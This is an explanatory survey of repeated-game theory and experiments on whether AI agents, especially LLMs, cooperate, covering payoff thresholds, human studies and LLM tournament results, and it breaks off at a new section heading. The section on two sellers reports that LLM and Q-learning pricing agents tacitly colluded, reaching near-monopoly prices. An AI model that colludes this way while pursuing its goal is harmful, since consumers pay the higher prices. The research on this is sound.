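# Timing, commitment and cheap talk in repeated interaction among AI agents

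## The dilemma, the agents and the ways an interaction can be timed

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and these programs increasingly deal with one another. Sellers use software to set prices against rivals who do the same, and trading programs trade with each other. Some companies now give such jobs to large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted pricing tools built on generative AI. These interactions can go badly wrong. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency traders, who rely on algorithms,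 played a major role.

Researchers who study repeated interaction ask when AI agents cooperate, when they exploit each other, and when they cooperate in ways that harm a third party. They use the vocabulary of game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others do. The answers depend a good deal on timing (whether the agents will meet again and which of them moves first), on what the agents can bind themselves to do, and on whether they can talk.

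### The dilemma in a single round

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners, two accomplices in separate cells who must each either confess (defect) or stay silent (cooperate).

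In the experiment in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), students played for points. The table below shows the payoffs from one version of the game. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff, and the second is player B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 40, 40 | 12, 50 |
| **A defects** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

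If B cooperates, A gets 40 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 12 by cooperating and 25 by defecting. Defecting is strictly dominant, meaning that it earns A more whatever B does, by 10 points in the first case and 13 in the second. B faces the same payoffs, so if both players pursue their own points, each gets 25, although each would get 40 if both cooperated.

The argument assumes only that A knows its own payoffs. A does better by defecting even if it is certain that B will cooperate, so distrust is not the cause of the dilemma.

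Any four payoffs in the same order (here 50 > 40 > 25 > 12) create the same dilemma, but their sizes matter once the game repeats. Together the players collect 80 points when both cooperate, 62 when one exploits the other and 50 when both defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore the best the pair can do in this game, since taking turns at exploiting each other would earn each player an average of 31 points a round instead of 40.

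Even unselfish players can face a prisoner's dilemma, because a payoff should already cover everything the player cares about. If A would feel so guilty about exploiting B that it would rather get 40 honestly than 50 that way, then 50 was the wrong number to write in that cell, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two saints raise money for hungry children in different cities, and the donor agency's rules put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

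### Strategies, equilibrium and reasoning backwards

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that fixes an action for every situation in which the player might have to act, including situations that never come up. In a single simultaneous round, it is one action. In a repeated game, it is a rule that covers every possible history of play, such as "do whatever the other player did last time".

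An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single round, because a player who alone switches to cooperating drops from 25 to 12. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 40 to 50 by defecting. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, as it is here, where each player gets 25 instead of the 40 from mutual cooperation.

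In the sequential version, A moves first and B sees A's move before choosing. David Hume described a case like this two centuries before game theory. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would profit from the other's help. The farmer who would have to help first refuses because he expects no help in return, and both lose their harvests.

We can solve such a game by backward induction, which starts with the last move. If A has cooperated, B gets 40 by cooperating and 50 by defecting, so it defects. If A has defected, B gets 12 by cooperating and 25 by defecting, so it defects again. A can foresee both replies, so it knows it will get 12 if it cooperates and 25 if it defects, and it defects too. The result is the same as in the simultaneous game, though in many other games the order of moves changes the outcome.

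If B had promised to copy A's move and A had believed it, A would have expected 40 points from cooperating and 25 from defecting, so it would have cooperated. But B would then have earned 10 points more by breaking its promise than by keeping it.

Backward reasoning also exposes a weakness in the basic idea of equilibrium. Suppose a large seller threatens to start a ruinous price war if a newcomer enters its market, and the newcomer believes the threat and stays out. Neither side gains by changing its own plan alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the seller never has to act on the threat. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those nobody expects. This one is not, because if the newcomer did enter, the seller would lose more by fighting than by sharing the market. Equilibria in repeated games mostly rely on the threat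 of punishment, so whether a player would carry it out comes up constantly.

### Two sellers in the same table

Two shops that sell the same thing can face the same dilemma as the prisoners. Each can charge a high price or a low one. If both charge the high price, they earn 40 each. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns 50, while the other earns 12. If both charge the low price, they earn 25 each. Charging the high price is cooperation, and charging the low price is defection. Real sellers choose among many prices, but they face the same temptation to undercut.

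The table leaves out the buyers, who pay for the difference between 25 and 40. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, defines collusion as a coordinated strategy by which firms increase their joint profits, usually at the expense of consumers, and calls it an antisocial form of cooperation. Colluding firms also supply less than competing firms would, so the harm is more than a transfer from buyers to sellers. Conitzer and Oesterheld, who want AI agents to cooperate, accept that people who want to prevent cooperation can ask many of the same questions. A discovery about what makes learning programs cooperate can therefore worry a competition authority even though it helps designers of AI agents.

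Collusion can be explicit, with firms discussing their joint strategy, or tacit, with each firm adapting to the other without communicating. The distinction matters legally because, as Dorner explains, United States courts applying the main antitrust statute look for an agreement, usually through evidence that the firms communicated. That law is hard to apply to two programs that arrive at the high price separately and without communicating.

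High prices alone don't prove collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) use the word only for high prices that rest on a scheme of reward and punishment. They discuss an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning programs held back output, which keeps prices up. The programs held back even more when they had no memory of past moves and no regard for the future. Such programs cannot punish anyone, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had failed to learn their best strategy. Similarly, any two agents that cooperate may have found a stable arrangement, or they may not yet have learned that defecting pays.

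### Q-learning programs and LLM agents

Most of the experiments use one of two kinds of agent. The older kind runs Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. The estimates sit in a grid with a row for every situation, or "state", and a column for every action. In the repeated dilemma the state could be what both players did last round. That makes four states and two actions, so eight estimates. After each round the program revises a single one of them, the estimate for the action *a* that it has just taken in state *s*:

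new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

Q(*s*, *a*) is the estimate, and π is the payoff the program has just received. The new state is *s′*, and max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest estimate in the row for that state, which is roughly the value of continuing with the actions currently estimated to be best. The discount factor δ sets how much later payoffs count relative to present ones, and at δ = 0 only the current round counts. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the new evidence shifts the old estimate.

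In an invented example, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. Both players cooperated last round, and the program's estimate for defecting in that state is 380. It defects and earns 50. In the new state, where it alone has defected, its highest estimate for any action is 250. The bracket comes to 50 + 0.9 × 250 = 275, and the updated estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation is 0.9 × 380 + 0.1 × 275 = 369.5. The estimate falls even though defecting earned the highest payoff in the game, because the state that follows has a low estimated value. Through such updates, a program with no concept of trust or revenge can learn to avoid provoking a rival.

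The program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. With some fixed probability it picks an action at random instead, since otherwise it might never learn the value of the other actions.

Learning this way is slow because each round corrects only one cell, and each cell needs many visits. Two sellers with ten possible prices each already produce 100 states and 1,000 estimates per program. The programs of Calvano and colleagues typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behaviour settled, and theory did not guarantee that it would. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, which is not the case when a rival is learning at the same time.

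An LLM agent is a large language model that receives a goal and a history as text and chooses actions or writes messages. In the main experiment of Fish and colleagues, each model had nontechnical instructions to maximize long-term profit and could see all past prices and the demand for its own product. The researchers did not tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer. Because the model had already been trained on large amounts of text, it did not need a long period of learning in the market.

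An LLM can also read a description of new rules and play, whereas a reinforcement-learning program (Q-learning is one variety) must be built for one set of rules, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval*. This is convenient for experimenters, but slightly awkward because the prisoner's dilemma was very probably in the LLM's training text. Of the four dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues tried, their models did best in this one, and they suspect that its simplicity or its frequency in the training text may be the reason. Researchers can also read a Q-learner's strategy more or less directly from its finished grid of estimates, but they have to infer an LLM's strategy from its moves and any reasoning it writes down.

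"Payoff" means something different for each kind of player. The students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment were paid $0.006 per point, so the difference between 40 and 50 points was worth six cents. For a Q-learner, the payoff is the number π that the experimenter feeds into the update rule, and the learning procedure favours actions that increase it. For an LLM, it is a number in a text, with an instruction to collect as much as possible. The model has no built-in mechanism for maximising that number, and the surrounding wording can affect its choices. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in the last few lines of their opening paragraph. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced consistently higher prices,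 with profits close to those of a monopolist.

Whether an LLM treats the points in the table as its payoffs is an empirical question. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested act as if they do in single rounds, where they consistently defect.

### What timing, commitment and talk change

Four features of the interaction can change what these agents do even when the payoff table stays fixed. The number of rounds determines whether a player can base its later moves on what the other did earlier, and so whether defecting now can lead to a lower payoff later. The order of moves changes what each player knows when it chooses, so two firms that fix their plans months apart but in secret are still moving simultaneously in the game theorist's sense. The power to commit lets a player visibly give up some of its later options, so that a promise like B's to copy A's move no longer depends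 on B's wanting to keep it. The chance to talk adds messages without changing the payoffs, so talk can affect the players' choices only by changing what they expect of each other.

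## Why repetition can make cooperation rational

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 10 points and faces no penalty. If the same two players may meet again, the partner can respond, and the defector may then lose far more than 10 points. Game theorists call this influence of expected later rounds on present choices the "shadow of the future".

### The grim-trigger threshold

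Suppose two players repeat the same round, called the stage game, and after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. The players can then expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds in total, which is two at δ = 0.5 and four at δ = 0.75. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, mention an equivalent interpretation in which the game never ends and δ is a discount factor, as in Q-learning.

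Now suppose that A's partner plays grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and defecting for ever after. Write *t* for the lone defector's payoff, *c* for the payoff from mutual cooperation and *d* for the payoff from mutual defection. If A always cooperates, its expected total is

*c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − δ).

If A defects at once, it gets *t* in this round and *d* in every later one:

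*t* + δ*d* + δ²*d* + … = *t* + δ*d* / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*t* − *c*) / (*t* − *d*).

In *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Ghidoni and Suetens credit this condition to a 1971 result by the economist James Friedman. With the payoffs 50, 40 and 25, the threshold is 10/25 = 0.4. By defecting, A gains 10 points now but loses 15 in every later round. At δ = 0.4, the expected number of later rounds is two thirds, so the expected loss is also 10 points.

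A cannot improve on this by cooperating for a while and defecting later. Because δ stays constant, A faces the same trade-off in the sixth round as in the first, so if cooperating was worthwhile in the first round, it is also worthwhile in the sixth.

The threat behind grim trigger is also credible. Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and a player who cooperated alone would get 12 instead of 25. Punishing is therefore in the punisher's interest, unlike the price war that the large seller threatened, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

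The threat of punishment loses its force if both players expect to forget a defection and go back to earning 40, which both would prefer. They can avoid this problem with a different punishment, in which the offender cooperates for a time while the victim defects. The victim then earns 50 a round and has no reason to end the punishment early. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that mutual cooperation in this game survives most formal versions of this objection, at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75.

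No punishment is harsher than grim trigger, since any player can secure 25 points a round by defecting. So no strategy can keep two self-interested players cooperating in every round if the continuation probability is below 0.4. This threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. It would be 0.72 if mutual cooperation were worth 32 points instead of 40, and 0.08 if it were worth 48.

### The folk theorem

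Permanent cooperation is only one of many outcomes that repetition can sustain. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. For any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, and that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself, some subgame perfect equilibrium yields those payoffs if the players are patient enough. Friedman proved this in 1971 for payoffs that both players prefer to an equilibrium of the single round. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended it in 1986 to all payoffs above the guaranteed minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma, the single-round equilibrium payoff and the guaranteed minimum are both 25 points.

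The standard version assumes that the same players keep meeting, each sees what the other has done, and there is no known last round. "Patient enough" means that δ is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the payoffs and the outcome in question.

Some of these outcomes are far from fair. Suppose B cooperates in every round while A defects in every second round. A averages 45 points and B averages 26, barely more than the 25 it would get from permanent mutual defection. If each side answers any departure from this pattern with permanent defection, the pattern is an equilibrium when δ exceeds about 0.94.

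Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, because the best reply to a partner who will defect in every round regardless is to defect in every round. So the folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible among patient players, but gives no reason to expect it. The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". He suggested that one natural way to choose among them, in the study of tacit collusion, is to assume that firms settle on an equilibrium only if no other would be better for all of them. Whether real players do this is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether they can talk about which equilibrium to play.

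### A known last round

Now suppose both players know that they will play exactly four rounds. In the fourth round, cooperating can't bring any later benefit, so both defect. Since nothing that happens in the third round can change this, both defect in the third as well. The same reasoning applies to the second round and then to the first, so the players defect in every round. This would also happen with a hundred rounds, or if the game might stop sooner, as long as the players know the maximum number of rounds.

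Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. As Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, defecting in the last round is best whatever a player believes about its partner. Defecting in the third round is best only if A expects B to defect in the fourth no matter what. The argument for defecting in earlier rounds depends on longer chains of such expectations, so a little doubt about B can make it fail.

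In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that uncertainty about a player's options, motives or behaviour could explain why people in experiments cooperate in games with a fixed end. For a simplified example using the payoff table, suppose A and B will play ten rounds, and A thinks there is some chance that B mechanically follows grim trigger instead of calculating. A considers cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. Against the mechanical player this earns 9 × 40 + 50 = 410 points, while defecting throughout earns 50 + 9 × 25 = 275. If B turns out to defect from the start, A switches to defecting after one round and finishes with 237 points instead of 250. A stands to gain 135 points or lose 13, so cooperating is worthwhile if the chance that B is the mechanical type exceeds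 13/148, or about 9%.

This also gives a selfish B a reason to cooperate. If it defects early, it reveals that it is selfish and earns 25 a round from then on. It does better by imitating the mechanical player until near the end, and its early cooperation makes it safer for A to cooperate. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate for much of a game in which they would have defected from the first round if each had been certain that the other was selfish.

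### Strategic risk

The grim-trigger threshold does not depend on the 12 points a player gets for cooperating alone, because the derivation assumes that the partner plays grim trigger and so never defects first. A real player has to consider that the partner may have settled on permanent defection, which is also an equilibrium.

Economists measure this danger by simplifying the game to a single choice at the start. Each player either always defects or cooperates conditionally by playing grim trigger. At δ = 0.5, the row player's expected totals are as follows.

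| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate conditionally** | 80 | 37 |
| **Always defect** | 75 | 50 |

Two conditional cooperators each earn 40 a round over an expected two rounds, or 80 in total. A permanent defector playing a conditional cooperator earns 50 in the first round and an expected 25 after that, or 75 in total, while the conditional cooperator earns 12 and then an expected 25, or 37 in total. Two permanent defectors each earn an expected total of 50.

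Cooperating is better than defecting by 5 points if the partner cooperates conditionally, and worse by 13 if the partner always defects. If *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates conditionally, cooperating is worthwhile when 5*p* ≥ 13(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 13/18, or about 0.72. Cooperation is an equilibrium here because 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.4, but a player who thinks the partner is 70% likely to cooperate conditionally should still defect.

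At δ = 0.75, the same four totals, read across the rows, are 160, 87, 125 and 100. Cooperating gains 35 points against a conditional cooperator and still loses 13 against a permanent defector. The required confidence falls to 13/48, or about 0.27. The loss is unchanged because the conditional cooperator suffers it only once, in the first round, and then defects as well. The possible gain is seven times as large because mutual cooperation has more rounds in which to earn points.

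With *s* for the lone cooperator's payoff, Ghidoni and Suetens give the general formula:

required confidence = (*d* − *s*) / [*c* + *d* − *t* − *s* + δ(*c* − *d*)/(1 − δ)].

Economists call this number the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, because it is the share of possible beliefs about the partner, on a scale from 0 to 1, for which defection is the better choice. When it is below one half, they call cooperation risk dominant, meaning that cooperation is the better choice even for a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In this game that requires a δ of at least 0.61. When δ is between 0.4 and 0.61, two players can sustain cooperation if they trust each other, but neither should start cooperating without some reason to trust the other. The order of moves can also matter, since a player who sees its partner's choice before making its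 own takes less risk.

The measure's obvious weakness is that it considers only two of the endless possible strategies. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, would give the same four totals as grim trigger. Other strategies, such as defecting at first to test the partner, would give different totals. So only evidence of how people actually play can justify the measure.

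### Experiments with people

The first experiments with a random ending gave the theory little support. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found in 1978 that first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% as the continuation probability went from about 0.1 to 0.9. But the subjects played against the experimenter, and their pay was not proportional to their points.

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reported a more careful test with 390 UCLA students. The students played each other, never met the same partner in two games, and earned money in proportion to their points. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. Students cooperated about 9% of the time in the one-shot games. Cooperation rose to 27% at δ = 0.5 and 37% at δ = 0.75.

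Dal Bó ran the other sessions with fixed lengths equal to the expected lengths of the random games, to check whether students simply cooperate more in longer games, regardless of any incentive from future rounds. The comparison is demanding because, for a player choosing between grim trigger and permanent defection, a game of exactly four rounds has the same expected total payoffs as a game with δ = 0.75. But the fixed game has a known last round, which gives a grim-trigger player a reason to defect at the end. In the first round, 46% of students cooperated when the die decided whether the game continued, and 35% when they knew there would be four rounds. By the fourth round, the figures were 35% and 11%, the latter close to the rate in one-shot games.

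Dal Bó also used two similar-looking payoff tables with thresholds on either side of one half, about 0.54 and 0.45. At δ = 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the 0.54 table and 19% with the 0.45 table. The threshold evidently matters, though 19% is far below the full cooperation that would have been an equilibrium.

Strategic risk partly explains the shortfall. In the experiment that the payoff table comes from, Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. They varied the continuation probability and the payoff from mutual cooperation to create six versions of the game. The table lists these in order of strategic risk, with the share of students who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all their games.

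| Payoff from mutual cooperation | δ | Lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium | Required confidence in the partner | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.72 | cooperating never pays | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 85% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in five of the six versions, but cooperation rates in those five range from 19% to 85%. Apart from one reversal among the riskiest versions, the rates rise as the required confidence falls. The distance between δ and the threshold predicts cooperation less well. δ exceeds the threshold by 0.42 when the payoff is 48 and δ = 0.5, and by only 0.35 when the payoff is 40 and δ = 0.75, yet far more students cooperated in the second case.

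These differences took time to appear. In their first game at the 40-point payoff, students cooperated more at δ = 0.5 (54%) than at δ = 0.75 (37%), the opposite of what the theory implies. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, first-round cooperation fell from 31% to 22% over roughly the first 120 rounds, while it rose from 47% to 71% where cooperation was risk dominant. In three of the nine risk-dominant sessions, however, cooperation was lower in the last game than in the first.

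*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) supports the same conclusion with much more data, pooling 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. By the seventh game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round when cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it was not. But when cooperation was an equilibrium without being risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. Risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation either. Cooperation rates were high only when subjects needed very little confidence that their partner would cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile. Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, but the main results hold without them.

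The threshold alone can be a very poor guide to whether people cooperate. In one game in the pool, very few people cooperated even though δ was 0.75, comfortably above the 0.5 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. A player needed 80% confidence in the partner, because a lone cooperator would lose 95 points instead of earning 12 on the scale of the payoff table.

The pooled data also give some support to the idea that people act on their beliefs about others. Subjects whose previous partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, who was usually someone else. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do and found the answers generally accurate. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most of the play in 15 of the 17 versions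 for which researchers had estimated or elicited strategies, so the two-strategy simplification leaves out less than it seems to.

If people cooperate less because they fear their partner will defect, removing that fear should make them more responsive to δ. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed it by having people play against a computer program and telling them it followed grim trigger. With their payoffs, the threshold was δ = 0.5. Among 100 university students, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. For games between people, estimates from the pooled data imply a rise from 16% to 63% between the same two values of δ once players have played 25 games, and a much smaller rise among beginners.

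But only two of the 100 students made the best choice in every round. At δ = 0.4, more than half cooperated in the first round, although defecting would have earned them more. Just over half cooperated at least once after their own defection had triggered the program's permanent punishment, when cooperating could only lose them points. Others began by cooperating and then defected in a round they apparently guessed would be the last. Some of what looks like mistrust when people play each other in ordinary experiments may therefore be difficulty weighing present against future payoffs.

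Strategic risk also helps to explain play in games with a known end, even though the theory of backward induction leaves no room for it. People cooperate more when such games have more rounds, and this seems to be mainly because there is more to gain from cooperating. Many researchers had supposed that longer chains of backward reasoning were too hard for people. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this by comparing a four-round game that had mild payoffs with an eight-round game that had a stronger temptation to defect and a worse payoff for the lone cooperator. They chose the payoffs so that the required confidence was about 0.4 in both. If the length of the reasoning were what mattered, people should have cooperated more in the eight-round game, but first-round cooperation stayed mostly between 40% and 60% in both, with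 no significant difference.

Cooperation did unravel, but slowly. With practice, subjects came to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on. The best reply to a partner who will defect from round five is to defect from round four, so defection began earlier as subjects played more games. In the eight-round version with mild payoffs, it began after about six rounds in the early games and after four or five in the later ones. Cooperation in the first round rose over the same games and was still close to 90% after 30 of them.

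## Whether AI agents respond to the prospect of future rounds

An LLM agent usually gets its information about future rounds from its prompt, which might state that the game has a 25% chance of ending after each round. A model that treats the points as its payoffs and follows the theory of repeated games should cooperate readily when another round is likely and defect when it is not. People do this to some extent, at least with practice. The evidence for LLMs is more mixed, and in some experiments the wording of the prompt affected the models' choices more than the stated probability did.

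### Different chances of another round

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments modelled on evolution. Each of the main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and of two LLMs. Every player played every other, and strategies that scored well gained copies while the others lost them. The prompt stated the payoffs (5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator), the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round.

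With these payoffs, the grim-trigger threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A 10% chance of ending gives a δ of 0.9, and a 25% chance gives 0.75. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases and carries little strategic risk, since a player needs a confidence in the partner of only about 0.06 and 0.2, respectively. A 75% chance of ending gives a δ of 0.25, at which a self-interested player should defect. The table shows how often each model cooperated. Only the two newer models played the 75% tournament.

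| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly followed the theory. In the 75% tournament, its count rose from 2 to 16 of the 24 players, while GPT-4o mini had none left by the third of five phases.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that GPT-4o mini turned to unconditional cooperation, but its cooperation rate is weak evidence for this. When matches last 1.3 rounds on average, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, so a model that always opens by cooperating and then copies its partner will look more cooperative as matches get shorter. The few times a partner exploited GPT-4o mini and the match continued, it cooperated again only 17% of the time, about as rarely as in the longer matches.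 It seems to have kept playing much the same reciprocal strategy and ignored the short horizon.

The models' written reasons fit this reading. In a sample from the 75% tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations mentioned the horizon, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations noted the 75% chance of ending and then gave the hope of building trust as a reason to cooperate. These explanations may not reveal what produced a move. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance, but Gemini's fall to 2% is far too large to be explained that way.

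Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six LLMs and told the models they were UCLA undergraduates. Some games continued after each round with a stated probability, as with Dal Bó's die, and others lasted a stated number of rounds. The models played with the payoff table whose threshold is 0.54, so cooperation was an equilibrium only in the games with δ = 0.75. The table below gives the percentage of cooperative moves.

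| | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| All six models | 16.2 | 21.4 | 24.0 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
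| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

A game with a continuation probability (δ) of zero is the same as a one-round game, and people played the two almost identically. The models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a continuation probability, even though it was zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5% to 100%. When δ increased from 0 to 0.75, people's cooperation rate quadrupled, while the models' average rose by less than five points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models react to the mention of a future but hardly at all to its likelihood. Changing δ also made little difference to the more recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested.

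DeepSeek-R1 and o1 almost never cooperated, even at δ = 0.75. Permanent defection is always an equilibrium, so this is a consistent way to play, but it gives no sign that either model took later rounds into account. Like them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length before answering, but it cooperated about two thirds of the time at δ = 0.75. The samples are small, with only about 32 decisions per model in each single-round treatment. The models also played against one another, so each model's cooperation rate in the longer games partly reflects how its partners played.

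### A known last round

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and told the models how many rounds they would play. The cooperation games all lasted ten rounds, so the results cannot show whether a longer game brings more cooperation, but they do show whether a model plays differently in the last round.

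Some AI agents clearly respond to the prospect of future rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and fell to zero in the tenth. It played rather like the selfish player in the theory of Kreps and colleagues, who maintains a reputation for cooperating until the end is near. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. Full backward induction would produce that pattern, but so would treating every round as a separate game.

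Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated 56% to 57% of the time in the last, when people typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that they don't reason backwards from the last round. Their cooperation declined over the ten rounds, but this may have little to do with the approaching end, because they played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect. Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after its partner defected, compared with 93% after its partner cooperated.

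A finding about one company's models may not hold for the next generation. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Google's models defected more than OpenAI's. Among the small models Affonso tested, OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50% (GPT-4o mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while Google's rose from 8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 57% (Gemini 3 Flash). The most capable models completed only one run against each fixed strategy in each game, so their individual figures are rough.

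### The same statement in different games

A model that understands why future rounds matter should cooperate more when it expects them, in any game where others can reward cooperation later. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this in seven games with small open-weight models from seven families. It used three versions of each model: the base model, trained only to predict text; a version trained on examples of good answers; and a version trained further on preferences or rewards.

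Each model read an invented record of past play and made one decision in round 41. In one prompt, this was the final round. In the other, there was a 99% chance of another round, the other players would see the move, and the model was told to maximise its long-run points. The prompts were otherwise identical.

In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated 61% of the time in the final round and 64% when the game would probably continue. The difference varied so much between model families that it may not be a real effect. The 61% is perhaps more surprising, because a self-interested player should never cooperate in the final round.

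The second prompt had a clear effect on cooperation in two other games, but in opposite directions. In a game where one player's heavy use of a shared resource reduces what the others get, it raised restraint by 15 percentage points. In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims an amount of money, and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. The players do best together if both claim a lot, but each gains by claiming slightly less than the other. The prospect of more rounds lowered the models' claims by 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so they cooperated less.

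Further training did not reliably correct this. In the shared-resource game, the effect grew from 6 points in the base models to 14 and then 25 in the trained versions. In a public goods game, where players contribute to a pool that benefits everyone, the prospect of more rounds raised contributions by 2.5 points in the models trained on examples but lowered them by 3.9 points in the models trained further.

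These averages probably understate how well the models respond, since they include records in which the partners had never cooperated, and future rounds give little reason to cooperate with such partners. But including those records doesn't easily explain why the same instruction makes models more cooperative in one game and less in another. The instruction also introduces a longer horizon and a new goal together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

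### How a longer memory can reduce cooperation

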